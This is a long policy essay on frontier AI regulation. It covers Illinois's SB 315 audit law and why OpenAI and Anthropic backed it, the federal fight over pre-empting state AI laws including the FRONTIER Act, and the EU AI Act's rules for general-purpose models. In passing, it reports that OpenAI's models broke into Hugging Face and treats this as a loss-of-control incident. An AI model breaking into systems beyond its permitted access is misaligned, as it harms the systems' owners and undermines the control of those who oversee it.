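OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 the week its text appeared, before either chamber had voted. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, late in the legislative process, so developer support is more likely to have influenced votes in Illinois than in California.

### Why they backed a law that binds them

Most of SB 315 required little change from the two companies, because they already published safety frameworks and reports on new models. On the day the House voted, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match all three state laws, according to Mondaq. But the act's most disputed clause, a yearly compliance audit, was new to American law, so the companies' existing practices explain their support for it less well than their support for the rest of the act.

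Audits would also bind their rivals. Anthropic had given a similar reason for supporting SB 53, and its statement on SB 315 praised "enforceable accountability". Google, Meta and xAI did not respond to Broadband Breakfast's questions about the bill (*Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill*, 2026). If Anthropic expected to pass an audit more easily than those companies would, the law would help it compete. In Illinois, it backed a stricter bill and opposed a liability shield that would have protected it too. That record fits a competitive motive, but it also fits a belief in stricter rules, and Anthropic's public statements aren't enough to tell the two motives apart.

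OpenAI says it wants uniform rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), describes a strategy he calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Uniform rules save a company money, so OpenAI probably does want them. But Niedermeyer had also warned against a patchwork of state rules when she supported SB 3444, even though neither California nor New York had given developers a liability shield like the one in that bill. OpenAI used the same argument for two very different bills, so it can't explain why the company moved from one to the other. Audits also introduced a difference into state laws that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as nearly identical.

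The prospect of a harsher law explains the switch better. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, while the bill that Anthropic preferred would have created new liability. SB 315 let OpenAI support regulation without accepting new liability. Lehane has since tried to limit what other states add. He calls safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits essential, and warns that going beyond them risks "policy creep". He also thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

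OpenAI's request in August that California strengthen SB 53 counts only partly against this explanation. The company made it after its models had broken into Hugging Face, when doing nothing would have looked bad, and a California law closer to Illinois's would also suit Lehane's strategy. OpenAI seems to have acted mainly to avoid liability and secure uniform rules. Anthropic seems to have wanted its competitors held to practices it already favoured.

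### The trade groups' objections

Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all called the audits premature, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. TechNet raised similar concerns in committee. Chamber of Progress is a trade group whose corporate partners have included Google and Andreessen Horowitz. A trade group has to consider members that are less ready for an audit than Anthropic or OpenAI. A company can also use a trade group to resist a popular bill without opposing it in its own name, though Google's silence doesn't prove that it was doing so.

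The day before the House vote, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that companies could not meet the audit requirement on the bill's timetable. In its summary of the testimony, NetChoice (2026) says no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for auditing the safety of frontier models, yet companies could face fines of up to $3 million. It also objects to vague terms, but one of its examples, "unreasonable catastrophic risk", doesn't appear in the act.

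After the vote, NetChoice asked Pritzker for a veto and warned that the mandate would "drive investment and talent out of Illinois". The warning was weaker than an exit threat because no developer said it would leave. As with SB 1047, a developer that moved staff to another state would still be subject to the mandate. Legislators estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News, so giving up customers in all three states would be expensive.

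### Who could do the audits

The audit requirement depends on auditing firms that barely exist yet. TechNet's representative told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Didech replied that legislators had looked into this and found that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work.

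Whether he is right depends on what the auditor has to judge. SB 315 requires an audit of compliance, which mostly means checking whether a developer did what its framework and the act require. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to have a senior executive review the results before release. An accounting firm can check that the test took place and that the executive saw the results, much as it checks a bank's internal controls. Judging whether the test would have detected a dangerous model takes rarer expertise. The act requires auditors to have worked with people with such expertise, but it doesn't require them to decide whether the developer's safety measures are good enough.

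Existing standards cover the first kind of work better. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and accountants have general rules for checking non-financial claims. Neither defines an acceptable risk from a frontier model. NetChoice is therefore right that no established method exists for auditing frontier safety, but an auditor checking compliance could draw on these standards. NYU Stern suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

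Auditors' independence may be harder to secure than their competence. The act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but doesn't define the term. In 2024 the accounting firm PwC agreed to resell OpenAI's products, and in 2025 Deloitte agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to its staff. If such deals count as a financial interest, some of the largest accounting firms can't audit some of the largest developers. A small specialist firm would have perhaps five to eight possible clients in the country, so it could lose much of its income if one left after a critical report. The act forbids a developer to pay for a good result, but the developer can still switch auditors the next year.

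California legislators have addressed these problems with two bills. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct. That would help expose careless or dishonest auditors, but enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor understands frontier models, and the bill by itself doesn't require any developer to have an audit. SB 813, as introduced the same year, followed a scheme much like Ball's, with the Attorney General approving the private bodies that certify developers. Those bodies would also set safety standards, which responds to the complaint that none exist. But certified developers would gain protection in court, which could leave injured people worse off if the standards were low.

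An established audit industry would have a financial reason to defend these laws. If six developers each paid $3 million a year, an invented figure, the market would be worth $18 million. That is very little for a large accounting firm but enough to support several specialist ones, and the market would grow if more states required audits or more companies passed the revenue threshold. There is a precedent in accounting, where fees rose after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audits of internal controls at large listed companies. Auditors would gain from keeping and extending the requirement, but not necessarily from making it stricter. No auditing firm appears among those who asked for changes to SB 315, so this support would have to develop later.

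### The charge of capture

Critics of AI policy see support from developers as a warning sign, and they have some evidence in Illinois. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators sought a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Anthropic requested changes to a bill that would regulate it, and the final text gave developers another year to prepare and more control over what regulators see.

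Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Through agenda-setting, a company could get what it wants before anyone drafts a bill. In Illinois, the agenda had shifted from liability and harm to children towards published frameworks by the time SB 315 had a text. Because the interviews only record experts' concerns, they can't show how often capture happens.

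Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety techniques to influence the law. When a company develops its own evaluations and safeguards, it shows policymakers a ready-made solution and steers them towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. SB 315 partly fits this description, because the auditor measures a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. But the act also makes that framework legally binding, with penalties for breaking it.

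The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits can strengthen technology companies' power and distract from structural reforms. Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that a weak law is as bad as none, or worse. Politicians can claim to have dealt with the problem, and public attention moves on. Companies can cite a clean audit as proof of safety even if it only confirms that they followed undemanding rules. Because laws are hard to reopen, a weak one may last for years.

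The best reply is that a weak law may be all that legislators can pass, and it is still useful. A commentator quoted by CNHI made this case for SB 315, calling it incremental progress and a low baseline. AEI's comparison of the three state laws likewise defends transparency as a first step. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own procedures, which outsiders could otherwise learn only from a leak. From 2029, the state agency must also tell legislators each year whether the act needs changes.

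The state laws passed so far are also evidence against the claim that weak laws prevent stronger ones. California passed a law without audits in 2025, and eight months later Illinois copied most of it and added audits. In New York, however, opponents used California's law to weaken a stricter bill. A mild law elsewhere can therefore help either side, depending on whether legislators treat it as a starting point or a limit.

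Trade groups fought the audit clause hard, which suggests it would have some effect, but companies also resist paperwork that makes nobody safer. NYU Stern calls the accountability SB 315 creates "real, if modest" and wants other states to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which SB 315 doesn't do. Lehane doesn't include such standards in his list of essential elements. If a state proposes them and OpenAI opposes them as policy creep, the critics will have a much stronger case.

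## The fight in Washington over overriding state AI laws

A company that loses a fight over an AI law in California, New York or Illinois can still ask the federal government to override the result. Federal pre-emption would cancel several state laws at once and block future ones. Its supporters have tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits, a letter to a state senator, an agency statement and a bargain between the parties. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a pre-emption law, and all three states had kept their frontier AI laws.

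Companies that oppose a state bill mostly need legislators to do nothing, but overriding state rules requires Congress to pass a new statute. The hurdles that usually help business block legislation therefore work against the opponents of state rules.

### A ban with nothing in its place

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. They put the ban in President Trump's budget bill because a budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes. But everything in a budget bill must concern federal taxes or spending, so the sponsors had to connect the ban to one or the other.

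The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, describes how Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to block state AI laws through a budget bill. His first version mentioned BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal programme to extend broadband, only in passing, and it bound every state whether or not it took new broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns. Cruz then tied the ban more closely to BEAD, to which the bill added $500 million. The think tank argued that the new wording still barred all state AI regulation and probably put states at risk of losing funding from the full $42.5 billion.

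Technology leaders backed the ban to avoid a patchwork of state requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper opposing the ban, argued that a ten-year ban would replace state laws "with nothing" and could stop people from suing over fraud or a wrongful death.

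The ban's breadth probably hurt it, because even groups that cared only about deepfakes or insurance claims had a concrete reason to fight it. It therefore faced many organised opponents instead of a scattered public. Frontier safety was a small part of the dispute because no state had yet enacted a frontier safety law.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, it was by then a five-year ban, which suggests that its sponsors had already tried to make it more acceptable. The margin overstates the opposition to pre-emption, since nearly all the ban's supporters must have voted to remove it, probably because they could see that it would lose.

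Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new wording by November. This time they sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which members are reluctant to vote down over one clause. Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium through either that bill or an executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). The attempt in Congress failed again, and Trump turned to an executive order.

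### Pressure without a statute

A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, works indirectly. *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* (Farmer, 2026) describes its main tools. The Attorney General had 30 days to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that the laws burden trade between states. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" laws. States with such laws would lose access to federal broadband (BEAD) money left over for purposes other than building networks, and federal agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.

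The department also had to flag laws that compel disclosure in ways that might violate the Constitution. This puts frontier laws at particular risk, because they rely mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. But Farmer points out that states can keep enforcing their laws until a court blocks them. Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

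In Utah, the administration helped to stop a bill with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked in sales at Google, had introduced HB 286, a frontier bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its duties:

- Large developers would have published a safety plan.
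- They would also have published a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to reach.
- Safety incidents would have gone to a state office within 15 days.
- Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, its sponsor, withdrew it, possibly because it no longer seemed likely to pass.

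The letter had no legal force. It probably worked because Utah's Senate leaders, unlike legislators in Sacramento, belonged to the president's party and had reason to want his goodwill. The president's influence has limits even among Republicans. Republican leaders in Illinois co-sponsored a stricter bill three months later, and Fiefia unseated a state senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Defying the White House on AI evidently did not end his career, though his win doesn't show that voters supported HB 286.

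### The case for one national rule

On March 20, 2026, the White House again asked Congress for a statute, with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership in AI. Republicans disagreed about how far pre-emption should go. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released the same month would have overridden state laws only where they conflicted with its provisions, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

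There are good reasons for a single standard. A company that serves the whole country may face different definitions, deadlines and forms in every state, and a small company has fewer lawyers to deal with them. A coalition argued in a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), that fragmentation threatened national security. It asked for temporary pre-emption while Congress worked out a lasting framework. Schruers gives a more specific example from online safety, where some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He told Keith's panel that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

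Such contradictions are much worse for a company than differences in strictness. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a developer can comply with both by sending every report within 72 hours, but it can't comply with two laws when one requires what the other forbids. The three frontier laws differ mostly in strictness, so the patchwork argument is weaker against them than against state AI laws in general.

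In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* attributes $39 billion of this to cheaper government purchasing and the other $561 billion, or 94 per cent, to extra tax revenue. The tax estimate depends on assuming that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and that the government would collect tax on the resulting growth. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

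In another CCIA analysis, Wagener estimates a benefit of up to $269 billion over a decade, with $65 billion from purchasing and up to $204 billion from taxes. The larger estimate is more than twice this total but includes a smaller saving on purchasing, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about growth. Neither breakdown subtracts anything for harm that state laws might prevent.

Repealing frontier safety rules alone would presumably produce only a tiny share of the $600 billion in claimed savings. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and California's SB 53 was the only frontier safety law among them when CCIA published the estimate.

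State legislators reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches before Congress chooses one. Legislators have also tried to reduce the differences between state laws, and Fiefia co-chairs a national task force for that purpose with a Democrat from Vermont. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law.

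### Colorado retreats before a ruling

Resistance can continue after a law passes. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerned discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

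The lawsuits don't fully explain Colorado's retreat, because legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, before the Justice Department had a task force to bring such cases. The suits may have sped up that retreat, and the companies and the administration got much of what they wanted without having to prove their legal case. A lawsuit, like a company's threat to leave, can work even when it is weak. Because Colorado changed its law before a court could rule on it, other states learned little about whether their own laws would survive a challenge.

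The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then took a different route, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would not bind the courts, though companies could cite it when they sue.

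### A bargain between the parties

By the summer, Congress had begun to discuss what would replace the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, links this to Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. Before the announcement, the administration had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to pre-empt state safety laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that pre-emption would need support from both parties, even with all three branches of government involved.

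Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the attempt in the House to override state AI laws. They published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page draft on June 4 and introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Trahan outlined another version on November 19. Each version would override less state law than the one before.

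| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Rules on how developers build AI models | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Only rules less protective than the federal ones |
| State rules preserved | Rules on how people use AI, and general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws | General laws, rules on AI use, protection of minors and state purchasing | Stricter frontier laws as well |
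| Outside checks on developers | Compliance audit every six months | Yearly compliance audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Additional audits when AI systems help to build new models |

The June draft would have frozen state rules for three years, and its own disclosure and audit duties would have expired at the same time. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft met objections from both directions. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the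 bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze on June 16. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws. Fiefia later gave a simpler reason, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping.

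The sponsors won allies by narrowing the pre-emption over the next seven weeks. The consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after the sponsors left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CCIA was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan published.

What the July bill offered in exchange for overriding state frontier laws was stricter than anything in those laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out these provisions:

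- A private body with a federal licence would judge whether the largest developers' safety measures were good enough. Auditors in Illinois only have to check whether a developer complied.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time.
- Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day. A breach that lasted a month could therefore cost $30 million, ten times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.
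- The heavier duties would depend partly on what a developer spends on AI. They would start at $1 billion over three years, combined with revenue of $50 million, and so would reach companies that raise large sums but earn little.

The summary also lists loss of control over a model as a reportable incident without requiring that anyone be hurt. With that wording, the bill would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed in the state laws. The states would lose the power to write frontier rules but could still help enforce them, because their attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue for penalties.

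Two weaknesses remained. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, although California and Illinois both provide one. The pre-emption clause was also ambiguous. It would have barred "new substantive obligations", which might cover only future state laws, but the summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

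The bill stalled in committee. The June draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could claim jurisdiction over it, so lawmakers split it into 11 bills, in addition to the FRONTIER Act. The 11 had cleared the House Science Committee by the end of July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

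### What the November elections measured

Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC network that wants one light national standard, spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic and favours stricter rules, said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These figures come from a report carried by NDTV Profit before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

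The win rates, 85 and 59 per cent, are poor measures of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose, using invented odds, that a group supports 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning, and eight in close races with even odds. It can expect 42 wins without changing a single vote, one more than Leading the Future's 41 out of 48. Public First's rate doesn't measure influence either, because it doesn't show how its candidates would have done without help.

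Spending patterns support this reading. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election filings shortly before the vote and found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, much of it for or against Alex Bores. His defeat is perhaps Leading the Future's best-known success, but it doesn't count towards the network's win rate because the network opposed him without backing the winner. It also spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, in a competitive race that she lost.

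Spending totals also vary. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that found $79 million across 68 congressional seats, well below the $117 million total of the two groups' figures. The higher figure may include state races and general costs.

Candidates who win with a donor's support may also disagree with the donor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The money may still buy access, which is useful to a group that mostly wants to block or weaken bills.

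The network lost some of its donors' support over its campaign against Bores. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. AI had clearly become salient, and Culpepper's theory predicts that business loses power when an issue becomes salient. But the poll combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of how a particular project would affect their town. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results make it riskier for a politician to side openly with the industry, but they don't measure support for frontier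 safety rules.

### A Democratic Congress and a federal floor

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. From January they can refuse to bring a pre-emption bill to a vote in either chamber. But they can't pass a safety law alone, because they are four votes short of the 60 they need in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman stressed the 60-vote requirement as a reason for advocates of regulation to compromise. A pre-emption bill would also need 60 votes, and if Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force.

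Democrats are not united on AI either. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, emphasises innovation and competitiveness in any federal law. The party flipped six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass AI laws. That would strengthen the argument against a patchwork of state laws while Congress debates it.

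Trahan's November outline would change the FRONTIER Act to floor pre-emption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones. It would also expand incident reporting and add duties for developers that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may move ahead without him. She had not published the full text by November 29.

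A federal floor meets the states' main objection but removes much of what the industry hoped to gain. Developers would face federal duties plus any stricter ones in California, New York or Illinois, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether companies would accept a floor at all. It may also be hard to tell which law is stricter. For example, federal law might require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, while a state requires one within 24 hours, but only if someone is hurt. The state's deadline is shorter, but its law covers fewer incidents. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

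There is more room for agreement than the dispute over pre-emption suggests. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, told Keith's panel on December 1 that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle issues such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Schruers said the aim was a harmonised national approach, not pre-emption for its own sake. They disagree on whether states may add to that approach. Losing Obernolte would also make it harder for Trahan to find the Republican votes that any version needs.

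The annual defence bill is moving faster. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A year earlier, House Republican leaders had considered using the defence bill to override state AI laws. In November 2026, members of both parties were instead trying to add stricter controls on AI chip exports, and both the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader supported the idea.

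The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. None of the three speakers on the December 1 panel predicted a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah's next session, and legislators there are considering adding mandatory audits.

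## The European Union's rules for companies based elsewhere

None of the five developers with the most computing power is European, and the EU's best-known developer, Mistral of Paris, is much smaller than any of them. The EU nevertheless adopted binding rules for frontier models more than a year before California did. The rules are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law that also covers the use of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Companies and several governments tried to remove, soften or delay the rules on models. They won concessions in 2023, but a later campaign for delay postponed only other parts of the Act.

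### What the Act requires of models

The Act calls a model such as GPT or Claude a general-purpose AI model, because it can perform many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This training threshold is a thousandth of the one in the American state laws. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, share certain information with the authorities and with companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

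The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. These developers must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as in the American laws, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

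The systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100 chips would reach it in about three days. Some models that may not meet the American threshold clearly meet the European one. Estimates disagree on whether GPT-4.5 passed 10^26 operations, for example, but all put it well above 10^25. But the Act has no revenue test, so it will cover more small developers as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

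The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for access to the EU market. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), it binds anyone who places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is located. A developer can avoid the Act only by keeping its models out of a market of about 450 million people. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* recommends conditional market access because it gives governments some leverage over firms they could not otherwise reach.

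### OpenAI's lobbying and Altman's two-day threat

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) noted that the proposal did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but that legislators might add rules for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and many members of the European Parliament then wanted rules for the models themselves. *Empires of Exceptionalism* (Lee-Makiyama and Lozano), a critical paper from the think tank ECIPE, calls ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" for European capitals and suggests that the Act might have failed without it.

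OpenAI was already lobbying the European Commission over the AI Act in 2022. In a paper that Time magazine later published, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. On May 24, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. On May 26, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

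This was a clearer threat to leave than anything OpenAI later wrote about SB 1047 in California, but the company dropped it almost at once. Europe was too large a market to abandon, and Google would gladly have taken OpenAI's customers there. Altman may also have meant the remark only as a statement about technical limits and been surprised by the reaction.

The quieter lobbying is more likely to have worked. The Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties on the developers of large models but did not treat the models as high-risk, and neither does the final law. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so it can't be credited to OpenAI alone. Digital companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to a report cited by Chatham House, a London think tank.

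### Three governments and the December 2023 compromise

The most serious opposition came from inside the EU. In November 2023, while the Parliament and member states were negotiating the final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, then seven months old, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Chun and colleagues describe President Macron openly lobbying for exemptions that would help open-source developers such as Mistral.

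American developers stood to gain from this without having to ask for it. Culpepper's account of structural power explains why the argument had more influence coming from Mistral than from OpenAI. The French government had based part of its economic plans on a domestic AI industry, while OpenAI employed almost no one in France.

The three governments could not stop the law alone. Together they represented nearly half of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council, where the member states vote, takes at least four countries. The Parliament also refused to accept an Act without rules for models. The Council and the Parliament reached a deal on December 9, 2023, after three days of talks.

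The Parliament got legally binding duties, backed by fines. The governments got several concessions in return:

- The stricter duties apply only above the compute threshold. Chun and colleagues report that 10^25 was a middle ground between 10^24 and 10^26, figures favoured by opposing camps in the Parliament and the Commission.
- Developers of open models escape some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content.
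- A code of practice, which developers would help to shape, would fill in most of the detail.
- Fines for model developers would start only in August 2026, a year after the duties.

France and Germany failed in their main aim of keeping the Act's duties for these models voluntary. Chatham House concludes that they weakened the requirements, which is true compared with what the Parliament wanted.

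Lee-Makiyama and Lozano offer two reasons why the EU passed its law while California's SB 1047 failed. First, every EU government could see that if the EU did nothing, member states might pass 27 different laws and split the single market. California faced no such risk when Newsom vetoed the bill. Second, European leaders decide collectively, so voters can't easily blame any one of them if a law goes wrong, whereas Newsom had to sign or veto alone. This fits Weaver's argument about politicians and blame.

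The same paper's third explanation is that European planners wanted to slow AI down so that their own companies could catch up. This explanation is weaker, because the governments with companies that might catch up fought hardest against the law's rules for models.

Past promises may also have helped the Act pass. Siegmann and Anderljung recall that in 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for an AI equivalent of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Von der Leyen was still in office in 2023 and could hardly let the Act fail, but Merkel had left, and her successor's government felt free to oppose the rules for models. Rhetorical entrapment, in which politicians' public commitments make it hard for them to reverse course, would predict both responses.

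Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. Some members of Parliament felt misled because France had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to American technology. By then, negotiators had settled the text and all 27 member governments had endorsed it.

### The code of practice and its holdouts

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The code of practice does, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer an agreed way to show that it complies. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another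 way.

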